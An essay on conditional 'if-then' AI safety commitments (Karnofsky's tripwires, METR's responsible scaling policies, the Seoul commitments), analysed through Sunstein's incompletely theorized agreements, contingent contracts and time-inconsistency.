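# Incompletely theorized agreement and conditional AI safety commitments

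## What a conditional AI safety commitment is and what it leaves undecided

A conditional AI safety commitment, or "if-then commitment", is a promise to have stated protective measures in place if an AI model turns out to have a stated dangerous capability, and to delay release or further development if those measures are not ready. Most of these commitments come from the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind had its own by mid-2024. At the time, even the best models probably lacked the capabilities that worried people, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, and nobody knew when or whether a later model would have them.

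A company sets out its if-then commitments in a safety framework, the document that explains how it will test, monitor and control its most advanced models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, describes the commitments as a key part of these frameworks. Most frameworks concentrate on the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and highly autonomous models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, "scaling" being the industry's word for building ever more capable models. The policy included a promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the capabilities of the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this promise as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

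### The form of the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea of conditional AI safety commitments the year before, described their form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. Each commitment names a threshold, which is the capability that activates it (Karnofsky calls this a "tripwire"), and a safeguard, which is the protective measure it then requires. It also commits the developer to delay if the safeguard is not ready.

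Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the skill to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still also want to. A model that could do the work of an expert adviser would give that skill to any determined person with access to it. He sets the threshold where a malicious person, with the model's interactive advice, would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he suggests this could mean a better than 10 percent chance for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise.

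Once a model crosses that line, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither safeguard is much use alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, which is called jailbreaking. And someone who has the weights can remove the refusal training, so even a jailbreak-proof model offers no protection once a thief has copied it. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development earlier, when warning signs show that a model is getting close to the line.

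These commitments depend on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. In the ideal evaluation, researchers would recruit novices, give some of them the model, and see who managed to build and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, much more often, sets of questions about chemistry and biology. These tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to give competent help with building a weapon. Doing well doesn't establish whether it could.

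Developers therefore leave a margin. Anthropic's first policy called for tests each time the effective computing power behind its models grew fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger action and the level the company feared. Karnofsky concedes that even careful testing will probably never rule the capability out completely, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and later improvements may let it do more.

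### One promise for people who disagree

Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments is political as well as technical. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he argues that people can adopt one without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent, which he calls a polarized topic, as long as they agree that certain situations would call for certain safeguards if they arose. He describes the weapons example as potentially an "appealing compromise" between people who think the capability could emerge imminently (pessimists) and people who think it is a very long way off, if it is coming at all (optimists). Pessimists can expect the commitment to bring serious safeguards soon, while optimists can expect it to require little beyond running some tests.

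The same claim appears a year earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a post by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals. The post calls such policies "desirable under both high and low estimates of risk". METR had in mind both people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want something like a moratorium, and people who think it is too early to worry and want to keep building, partly to learn what the threats are. If a developer ties its progress to test results, development should halt where dangerous capabilities appear and continue where the worries were overblown.

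METR added a condition in brackets that the evaluations have to be accurate enough. If a test misses the capability, the optimists get their way by default, and if it keeps raising false alarms, the pessimists do. Partly for this reason, METR says a good policy needs more than a threshold, a safeguard and a delay. It also needs procedures for catching early warning signs, and accountability, which means that outsiders can check whether the company is keeping its commitments and that the company does not rewrite the policy hastily or in secret.

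Karnofsky's account and METR's are not independent, because Karnofsky worked with METR to define responsible scaling policies and make the public case for them, and METR's post thanks him for help with framing and language. Both texts describe an intended appeal, but neither reports that optimists and pessimists had in fact signed up for the reasons given.

Both also acknowledge limits to this appeal. METR amended its post a month after publication because some readers feared it would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, supposing the world could reliably achieve one. Karnofsky grants that no framework of this kind is likely to be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent. At the other end, some people reject weighing a technology's costs and benefits in advance. The claim is therefore about the broad group between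 these positions. They would settle on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it, as people do in law and politics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

### Likelihood and price

People in that middle can disagree about two things. The first is whether, and how soon, a model will reach the threshold. An if-then commitment explicitly leaves this open, since it applies only if a model gets there. The second is how much cost or delay is justified once a model has reached the threshold. The commitment seems to answer this by requiring the developer to wait until the safeguards are in place, apparently for as long as that takes.

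Karnofsky gets to that answer by assumption. Whether a given commitment is wise depends, he writes, on the specifics of the risk, and for the rest of his example he provisionally supposes a version whose benefits exceed its costs. He came back to the point that December. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, and he counts among the costs any delay or restriction of the model's useful applications. In symbols, let D₀ be the expected damage without the safeguards and D₁ the expected damage with them. Let C be the cost of the safeguards themselves and L the benefits lost through delay or restriction. The commitment is then worth keeping when

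D₀ − D₁ > C + L

Karnofsky calls this a high bar. To meet it, he looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion.

People can still dispute every term in that inequality after a model has crossed the threshold. In an invented example, two executives agree that their new model can guide a novice through making a weapon. One thinks that releasing it without safeguards carries a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. The other doubts that many people want to build such weapons and puts the chance at 0.01 percent, an expected loss of $10 million. If the safeguards would remove nearly all of the risk but cost $200 million in delay, only the first executive will want to wait. Another capability evaluation cannot settle their disagreement, because they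 already agree about what the model can do and differ only on whether the safeguards are worth the cost.

Karnofsky expects such disagreements. He thinks judgment calls about likelihood and risk tolerance will inevitably play a large role in which commitments companies and governments make. He wants input from the general public because deciding which potential catastrophes justify costly safeguards involves value judgments.

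The early proposals allowed for exceptions when waiting would demand too much of a developer. METR suggested that a company might in some scenarios keep scaling if it judged the risks from its rivals' scaling to be unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky calls provisions of this type "escape clauses". A developer with such a clause has promised to wait only as long as waiting does not mean falling behind someone less careful. This partly settles how much the developer must give up to keep its commitment, but it makes the commitment much weaker than the bare if-then sentence seems to imply.

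In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between agreement on thresholds and agreement on what should follow from them. In autumn 2024, they asked 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society about 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should report when a model exceeds one. They reached no consensus on how to justify any specific threshold, or on what a company should do after a breach beyond reporting it.

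The agreement in that survey should be read with some caution. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents directly whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that they were. The disagreement is stronger evidence, because respondents expressed it despite this possible influence.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments took up the if-then form in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among them, as were Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies have joined since, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The commitments are voluntary. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI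 Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, each company undertook to:

- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France;
- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how it arrived at them;
- describe how it will identify and apply safeguards that keep risks within those thresholds;
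- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards can bring the risk back down.

The text contains all three parts of the if-then form. As expected, it doesn't forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive, so it leaves the likelihood question open. But it also doesn't define "intolerable" or "adequately". Each company decides what those words mean, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate, and may later change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. Sixteen companies could therefore sign the same text without agreeing on how much delay any particular danger would justify.

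Companies' frameworks commit them to different actions when a model crosses a risk threshold. Meta's commits the company to stopping development if a model reaches its critical risk level and nothing can mitigate the danger. Amazon's, as Bengio and colleagues summarize it, commits the company not to deploy a model publicly past the threshold without appropriate safeguards. Halting development is likely to be the more demanding commitment, since it stops work on the model as well as its launch. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what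 a company would decide.

Only those twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) nevertheless judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. California law now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

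## Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Karnofsky's claim that optimists and pessimists about AI can accept the same if-then commitment closely resembles an idea in legal theory. Judges have to decide cases together, even though they often disagree about what justice requires, what punishment is for or how to read a constitution. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) tries to explain how they do this.

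Sunstein argues that judges usually agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, and leave the larger questions alone. To theorize a decision completely, a judge would need a general theory of what is right, plus every step leading from that theory to the verdict. Few people have all of this for any subject, and groups almost never do. Sunstein thinks a court that keeps quiet about fundamentals is often doing its job well. In a 2007 essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, he applied the argument to constitutions and the people who write them.

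### Three kinds of partial agreement

Sometimes people agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. Sunstein calls this an incompletely specified agreement, and constitutions contain many of them. Drafters who could never agree about blasphemy or election spending can still write a guarantee of free speech and leave those disputes to their successors. This gives a divided country something stable to start from, but as Sunstein points out, it can also conceal how much people disagree about actual cases.

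People may also agree on a moderately general principle while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and its applications. For example, two judges might agree that a government may restrict speech only if the speech creates a clear and present danger. One might accept this principle because free debate produces better policy, and the other because the state owes each citizen respect as a thinking adult. They could still disagree about whether it protects a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is somewhat similar. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who took part in UNESCO's inquiry into human rights, recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. They agreed much less about what those rights required of governments.

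Sunstein is most interested in agreement on a particular result and a low-level reason for it. For example, one supporter of protecting an endangered species may believe that people have duties to nature, another may worry about the stability of the ecosystem, and a third may hope that the species will yield a medicine. They can all agree to protect it because it is close to extinction. That reason is "low-level" because it covers this case and very similar ones without explaining why extinction matters.

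These agreements put off different disputes. People who agree only on a general principle still have to find out what it commits them to do. Agreement on a particular result settles exactly what people will do, but they may never learn whether they share any deeper belief.

### From the abstract to the particular

Sunstein recommends that judges who disagree about an abstraction look for something more specific on which they agree. He calls this conceptual descent. Philosophers often do the opposite and look for a more general principle that would settle the disagreement.

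Suppose a state sets a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. Some people support the limit because it prevents deaths and others because it saves fuel, while someone who dislikes it may still accept that the legislature had the authority to set it. Because the number is settled, a police officer who clocks a car at 80 and the judge who imposes the fine can both apply the limit without debating the reasons for it. They may even disagree about whether fines exist to deter people or to punish them.

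Montana tried the alternative from late 1995 until 1998, setting its daytime limit for cars at whatever speed was "reasonable and prudent". In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the state's supreme court threw out the speeding conviction of a man who had been driving at 85 mph, because the rule was too vague. The officer who stopped him had offered no opinion on what speed would have been lawful. Montanans could all agree that people should drive prudently, but drivers could not work out from that how fast to go.

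Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write guidelines for federal judges, whose sentences for similar crimes varied widely. The commissioners could not agree on the purpose of punishment. On a "just deserts" view, a sentence should match the offender's blame and the harm done, while on a crime-control view it should be whatever best prevents future crime. Following either view consistently would have meant ranking every federal offence by a standard that supporters of the other view rejected. So the Commission analysed about 10,000 past cases and used the average sentences as the starting point for its guidelines. It deliberately departed from them in some areas, such as by treating white-collar crime more harshly.

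The averages gave the commissioners a figure for each offence without their having to derive it from a theory. The Commission also expected that in most cases both philosophies would lead to much the same sentence. Sunstein sees this as conceptual descent, because commissioners who could not agree on a theory of punishment agreed on a table of sentences. But if judges had been too harsh or too lenient in the past, the averages carried the mistake forward. Paul Robinson, the only commissioner to vote against the guidelines, objected that they had no principled basis.

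### What the parties gain by leaving theory out

Sunstein claims several advantages for deciding this way. The simplest is that people who have no hope of agreeing on fundamentals can still reach a decision. A society in which every lawsuit turned into a fight over fundamentals would not be stable for long. Deciding this way also lets people treat one another with respect. A judge who rules against a religious claimant on a narrow ground hasn't told him that his faith is mistaken.

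The most important advantage of deciding a case on narrow grounds is that the losing side loses only that case. The court has not rejected the losing side's theory, so that side may win next time. People who oppose the ruling can therefore obey it without renouncing their beliefs. If a court instead announced that utilitarianism was the official philosophy of the law, everyone who rejects utilitarianism would have a reason to resist the judgment, including people with no stake in the case.

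An if-then commitment gives optimists much the same protection. Managers who think talk of AI catastrophe is overblown can promise to test their models for weapons knowledge without announcing that they have changed their minds. If a model reaches the threshold, they have to add safeguards, but they can still think most of the predicted dangers are fanciful. Pessimists, likewise, can accept a rule that lets development continue below the threshold without conceding that development is safe.

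Finally, an agreement with little theory in it is easier to extend. American courts and legislatures that had condemned racial discrimination went on to restrict discrimination by sex, age and disability, one analogy at a time. They did so without first agreeing on a complete theory of equality, which might have ruled out some of the later steps. Sunstein thinks a legal system with a complete theory would have trouble responding to new facts or changes in people's values.

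### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges could not do without theory for long. In *In Praise of Theory*, a lecture published in 1997, he discussed a woman who was harmed by a drug that several companies had made and who cannot show which company's pills she took. A court could let her recover damages from all of them, or it could rule that no one has to pay for harm they haven't been shown to cause. Lawyers can find precedents that support either answer. To choose between them, a judge has to know which similarities between cases matter, and that depends on the purpose of liability law. Dworkin argued that an analogy is a way of stating a conclusion, and that the judge needs a theory to reach it.

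Dworkin thought judges could usually start from the problem in front of them and rely on principles that nobody challenges, without beginning from moral philosophy. But a challenge can always come, and then the judge has to move up to a more general principle to see whether the familiar rule is justified. He called this justificatory ascent, the reverse of Sunstein's conceptual descent. A judge can't know in advance how far up she will have to go. On Dworkin's view, if she refuses to ascend, she still relies on a theory that she hasn't examined.

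Sunstein (1997) replied in *From Theory to Practice*, in the same volume of the *Arizona State Law Journal*. He had made much of his case before the lecture, in the 1995 article, which criticized Dworkin's earlier work. Dworkin had imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability and finds the theory that best justifies the law as a whole. Sunstein objected that real judges are short of time, sit with colleagues who hold other theories, and can do great damage if they impose a large theory that turns out to be wrong. He thought a democracy should develop its largest ideals mainly through politics. The 2007 essay again defends theoretical modesty as a sensible default, without forbidding judges to use theory.

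Dworkin and Sunstein are partly answering different questions. Dworkin asks what would justify a decision, while Sunstein asks what a divided group should say when it makes one. A judge can privately hold a full theory and still sign a narrow opinion. But Dworkin and Sunstein do disagree about unexpected cases, and there I think Dworkin's argument is stronger.

Suppose a company sets a threshold for models that help novices make biological weapons. Its new model doesn't help novices, but it lets a trained biologist do in a month what used to take years. Whether that counts depends on why the company chose novices. It may have done so because there are so many of them, or because it assumed that experts needed no help. People who accepted the threshold for different reasons may now disagree about whether the model has reached it, and they can't settle this by rereading the wording.

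### When the parties need more theory

Sunstein accepts much of this. He writes that judges need a fair amount of theory to decide some cases at all and to decide others well. He also accepts that agreement isn't valuable in itself, since people can agree on something unjust, and that parties who were content with a shared result sometimes split when they have to theorize more completely.

American law on endangered species, one of Sunstein's own examples, shows how this can happen. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act almost unanimously in 1973. The Act lists the aesthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational and scientific value of species without ranking them, so nobody had to say how much a species was worth. It also forbids federal agencies to jeopardize a protected species. The government later listed the snail darter, a fish about three inches long that lived in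 a stretch of river in Tennessee where a federal agency had nearly finished a dam, at a cost of more than $100 million. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Act allowed no exception and stopped the dam. Congress responded within months by creating a committee that could grant exemptions. When the committee refused to exempt the dam, Congress exempted it in 1979.

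The Act has the same form as an if-then commitment: if a species is on the list, no federal project may jeopardize it. Legislators could support that rule for very different reasons while it seemed inexpensive. They had put off deciding how much cost or delay is justified once the condition is met, and the dam forced them to decide.

### A proposal for AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's idea in AI policy. They worried about a split between researchers who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worked on the possible dangers of much more advanced systems. They thought people often overstated these differences, and that policymakers might come to treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. Their cautionary example was nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between the researchers Eric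 Drexler and Richard Smalley left an oversimplified picture of the subject. They contrasted this with the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists kept to a common position on policy and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. They consider a disagreement intractable if nobody is likely to resolve it soon or if people lack the time to reason it through. This includes disagreements over scientific uncertainty as well as moral philosophy, especially where nobody knows how to get the information that would settle the question. Including scientific uncertainty matters for if-then commitments, because Sunstein's examples mostly concern values.

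Stix and Maas sketch several policies that both groups of researchers could support. One is a set of norms for publishing AI research that others might misuse. Some people would want these norms because of crime and misinformation today, and others because of what might follow if developers openly shared far more advanced systems. They also suggest work on disinformation, on tools that manipulate or monitor citizens, and on military AI, where activists, lawyers and institutions from both sides had already cooperated for years. Apart from the military case, there is no evidence yet that the two groups would work together on these proposals.

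They name three limits. An incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because the parties have not explored their disagreements and so do not know which future question will break it. This risk depends on how much AI and its effects change. The agreement is also a stopgap, since the parties will eventually need the deeper debate they skipped. Finally, if the parties settle early on one policy, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another.

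Incompletely theorized agreements can also be too vague. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that has specified safety tests with the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They say that parties who agree only on the statement have made it harder to argue openly about principles and still have no concrete policy. They therefore advise keeping such agreements close to actions that someone can take.

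They also admit that anyone who recommends this kind of agreement already accepts two disputed claims, that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying debate is intractable. They expected many scholars of AI policy to accept both, though a committed optimist might not.

### Where if-then commitments fit

If-then commitments vary in how much they specify, so they belong to more than one of Sunstein's kinds of agreement. A commitment with a testable threshold and named safeguards comes close to agreement on a particular result, and works much as the 65-mile-per-hour limit does. For example, a developer might promise to hold back any model that scores above 60 percent on a certain test of laboratory troubleshooting until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying and failing to jailbreak it. People can check the score and the team's results whatever they think about the chance of catastrophe.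 To support the commitment, they need only a low-level reason, such as that a model this useful in a laboratory should not be easy to misuse.

The Seoul commitments are at the other end of the range because they leave "intolerable" and "adequately" undefined. Almost anyone can accept these words, just as almost anyone can accept "reasonable and prudent". A text that uses "severe risk" and "adequate" measures without defining them is only an incompletely specified agreement. It can still be useful, as a constitution is, but until a company writes its own framework, outsiders cannot tell what the company has agreed to do.

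Karnofsky's weapons example falls between Sunstein's mid-level principle and a particular result. It resembles a mid-level principle because people can dispute the theory behind the rule, and also when a novice's chance of success is "substantial" or when safeguards "reliably" keep the advice from him. The figures in Karnofsky's footnotes move it closer to a particular result, but a figure of 10 percent gives people little help when they can't measure the chance directly, the way a police officer measures speed with a radar gun.

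Exact wording also has drawbacks. A driver who does 65 in thick fog is within the limit and still dangerous, and a model could likewise stay below every listed threshold but be dangerous in a way nobody had listed. Exact wording may also put off signatories, because they can see more clearly what they might have to give up. Anyone who follows Stix and Maas's advice to be concrete may therefore have to accept a smaller coalition.

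### A decision made in advance

The comparison with courts fails because the timing differs. A court rules on events that have already happened, while people who adopt an if-then commitment decide what a developer will do later, with a model that doesn't exist yet. The commitment is therefore more like a speed limit or a sentencing table than a verdict. But drivers obey speed limits every day and know what they give up by doing so. A developer may not learn how much its commitment requires it to give up until a model reaches the threshold, much as Congress learned what the Endangered Species Act could require when the Act blocked a nearly finished dam.

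The disagreement between optimists and pessimists is also different because it is largely about facts, whereas no event will settle the centuries-old argument over whether punishment should repay wrongdoing or prevent it. Optimists and pessimists differ over the likelihood question, which is whether, and how soon, a model will reach the threshold. A model that clearly reaches it will settle the question, though models that fall short will not, since a pessimist can always point to the next one. Stix and Maas are right that people can set scientific uncertainty aside in order to agree, but they stress the case where nobody knows how to get the missing information. An if-then commitment includes a method for getting it, the capability evaluation. The parties can therefore stay silent about the likelihood question only for a time, and none of them knows how long.

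A litigant who loses on a narrow ground keeps his theory intact. But when a model reaches a threshold, the optimists who thought that capability was decades away turn out to be wrong, and they must immediately start funding safeguards or accepting delay. They can still argue that the danger is small or that the delay isn't worth it. That dispute depends partly on values, so it is closer to the ones Sunstein had in mind. A test result doesn't settle it, but the developer can no longer put it off.

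One of Sunstein's replies to Dworkin, that judges lack time, is also weaker here. Judges have parties in front of them who need a decision, but a developer that adopts an if-then commitment has until a model reaches the threshold, possibly years, to work out how much delay it would accept and why. If it hasn't done so by then, it will have to decide when delay is most expensive. A court can also enforce its judgment against an unwilling loser, whereas a developer that has made a voluntary commitment judges its own compliance.

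## Why the same conditional promise suits people who expect different futures

Speed limits and sentencing tables help people act together when they disagree about values, but optimists and pessimists about AI disagree largely about what will happen. Business negotiators have a standard tool for that kind of disagreement, the contingent contract, which sets out in advance what each party will do depending on how an uncertain event turns out. O'Reilly's *Truth 32. Contingent agreements*, a chapter from a negotiation handbook, calls these contracts "if-then agreements". Negotiators use them when no data can settle a dispute, or when the two sides can't agree on what the data mean.

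### A deal built on disagreement

In *3-D Negotiation* (2006), Lax and Sebenius argue that differences between the parties are an often overlooked source of value, though negotiators are usually advised to look for common ground. In one of their examples, an entrepreneur wants to sell her electronics company to a buyer who likes it but doubts her forecasts, and they can't agree on a price. So the buyer pays a fixed amount now and promises more later, depending on how the company performs. The seller expects to collect the second payment and values it highly. The buyer doubts he will ever owe much, so the promise seems cheap to him.

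The gains from such a deal can be large. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, a player, Jessie, negotiates with the Sharks over a bonus that the team will pay if it wins the title. Jessie puts the chance of winning at 60 percent, and the team puts it at 10 percent. Each extra dollar of bonus is therefore worth 60 cents to Jessie but costs the team an expected 10 cents. If they agreed about the odds, the bonus would be worth the same amount to Jessie as it cost the team.

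The compromise Karnofsky described in his Carnegie Endowment paper works in much the same way, except that the pessimist expects to receive what was promised and the optimist expects to give up very little. In *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation advises negotiators that parties who bet on their predictions can "live with" their differences.

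The comparison is imperfect because Jessie and the Sharks disagree about the odds but agree about what a dollar is worth. Optimists and pessimists are bargaining over safeguards and delay, and they may also disagree about what those are worth.

### What makes such a contract sound

Lax and Sebenius say a deferred payment needs proper incentives and monitoring. Both sides have to be able to tell whether the event that triggers the payment has happened. A homeowner who commented on the Program on Negotiation's page described charging a builder $250 for each day the work ran late. The contract included exact plans and an independent inspection, so nobody could argue about what counted as finished. AI evaluations are much less precise than building inspections.

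The party that pays should also have little influence over the event that triggers the payment. Herman Leonard and Richard Zeckhauser's *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* (1985) describes a company that wanted an artist to design something it would sell in sets. Owing a royalty on every set might have tempted the company to put less effort into selling them. The company and the artist settled on a fixed fee. A developer that evaluates its own models faces a similar temptation, because a half-hearted test may spare it the cost of the safeguards.

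Another danger is that one side knows more than the other. A homeowner who doubts that a contractor can finish on time might offer a bonus for doing so. Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor cited by the Program on Negotiation, warns that the homeowner may be misinformed and end up overpaying. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, so a developer might accept a threshold that sounds strict because it already knows its next model won't reach it.

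Finally, the contract must penalize whoever breaks it. The Program on Negotiation advises negotiators to set penalties large enough to keep the other party on target. It also describes contingent contracts as self-enforcing, since nobody has to renegotiate when something unexpected happens. But this is only true if something forces the losing side to honor the terms. A homeowner can hold back part of a builder's fee, and the seller of a company can sue for the second payment. Outsiders have much less power to hold a developer to a voluntary promise.

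### When to sign and when to comply

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose a party, such as the management of an AI company, is deciding whether to adopt an if-then commitment. It signs if

b − e + p(v − c) > 0

Here b is the benefit of signing, such as goodwill from staff, customers and governments, and e is the cost of running evaluations. p is the party's own estimate of the probability that a model will reach the threshold. If a model does, v is the value the party puts on having the safeguards, and c is their cost, including any delay. In Karnofsky's test for a worthwhile safeguard, v is the reduction in expected damage, D₀ − D₁, and c is C + L.

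Once a model reaches the threshold, the party has already received b and spent e. Its forecast no longer matters either, because the event has happened. The party then complies only if

v − c + s > 0

where s is the exit cost, which is what the party loses by abandoning or weakening its commitment. Suppose that b = 5, e = 1 and c = 100 for everyone.

| Party | p | v | Score at signing | Score at the threshold |
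|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.6 | 1,000 | 544 | 900 + s |
| Optimist about likelihood only | 0.02 | 1,000 | 22 | 900 + s |
| Optimist about likelihood and price | 0.02 | 40 | 2.8 | −60 + s |

The pessimist and both optimists sign, although she thinks the threshold is 30 times as likely to be reached as they do. If a model reaches it, she and the optimist who shares her view of the safeguards will both want to implement them, even if they would lose nothing by breaking the promise. The optimist who thinks the safeguards are worth only 40 will break the promise unless he would lose more than 60 by doing so.

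The conditional form makes the commitment acceptable to an optimist who disagrees with the pessimist only about likelihood. If the pessimist demanded the safeguards immediately, whatever the company's models could do, they would certainly cost 100. She would expect a benefit of 600, but the optimist would expect only 20 and refuse. Under the if-then commitment, he bears the cost only in circumstances where he agrees the safeguards are worth it.

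A hidden disagreement about how much a party would lose by keeping the promise can break the agreement, even though a disagreement about how likely the condition is to be met does not make it less stable. The first kind is easy to miss because the optimist's low estimate of p makes it look tiny. He thinks keeping the promise would leave him 60 worse off, but at a 2 percent chance he counts that as an expected loss of 1.2, which is less than the net benefit of 4 that he gets from signing.

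He would sign even if he thought the safeguards were worthless and scored them at 2, so his signature is almost no evidence of how much delay he would accept. The pessimist's signature is better evidence. She thinks the threshold will probably be reached, so she would sign only if she valued the safeguards at more than about 93.

The optimist may sincerely intend to keep the promise, and he has reason to sign even then, because he would still score 2.8 if it were impossible to break. If he intends to break it and expects no penalty for breaking it, he scores 4. In *Betting on the Future* (1999), Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended contingent contracts to managers and counted exposing deceit among their benefits. A builder who is bluffing about his deadline should refuse a penalty for lateness. This works less well if the builder thinks he will probably never face the penalty, or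 if there isn't one.

A signatory can also lose his reason to support the commitment before a model reaches the threshold. An optimist who values the safeguards at 40 gains from signing only while he puts the probability below about 6.7 percent. If impressive new models raise his estimate to 10 percent, his score falls to −2 and he would no longer sign. If weakening the commitment would also attract less criticism now than after a dangerous test result, he has a reason to weaken it early.

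### The veil of uncertainty

Constitutional theorists have a different explanation of why people accept rules that may later work against them. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people choosing a lasting rule can't predict whether it will help or hurt them in future disputes, so even selfish people have a reason to pick one that treats everyone tolerably well. Buchanan later called this the veil of uncertainty.

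Some laws create this uncertainty on purpose. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule discussed such rules in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001). For example, under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise don't know whether they will still be in office to receive it.

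AI companies wrote their first if-then commitments under this kind of uncertainty. None of them knew for certain whose model would reach a threshold first, which capability it would involve, or whether it would happen just before an important launch. A company could hope that the rule would mostly restrain its rivals. But a company that was well ahead faced less uncertainty, because it could expect to reach the threshold first.

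The veil and the contingent contract offer different reasons for making the same promise. People behind a veil accept a rule because they don't know how it will affect them, while parties to a contingent contract accept the terms because they think they know and their predictions differ. The optimist who gives the threshold a 2 percent chance of being crossed is fairly confident that he won't have to do what he promised. On either explanation, agreement is easiest to reach before any test results arrive, because a company can't remain uncertain or optimistic once a result shows that it must act.

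### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when someone makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the classic paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, uses the example of houses on a flood plain. A government that wants to keep people from building there does best to announce that it won't pay for flood defences. But if people build there anyway, the government does best to protect them. People who expect this ignore the announcement and build.

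Patents have the same problem. Inventors work harder if the government promises them a monopoly on what they invent. Once the invention exists, though, the public would gain if the government broke the promise and let everyone use it. This gives the government a reason to break its promise even if its aims haven't changed, because it already has what the promise was meant to secure.

The optimist who differs from the pessimist over how much the promise will demand is in a similar position. He received the goodwill when he signed, so when a model reaches the threshold, only the burden of keeping the promise remains. The optimist who shares the pessimist's view of the safeguards doesn't have this problem, because he would choose them even without the promise.

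Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules that are difficult to change. For the optimist who differs on price, the equivalent is an exit cost above 60. He may want such a cost, because outsiders who expect him to leave will give him less credit for signing. If the benefit of signing fell from 5 to 2, an optimist who meant to keep his promise would score −0.2 and would not sign.

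### What happens to treaties when countries learn more

Countries negotiating over climate change also have to decide what to do before they know how bad the damage will be. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) describes two opposing views on whether this uncertainty helps them agree. Oran Young thought it does, because countries negotiate before they know who will win or lose. Richard Cooper thought they would agree only after most of the uncertainty had gone.

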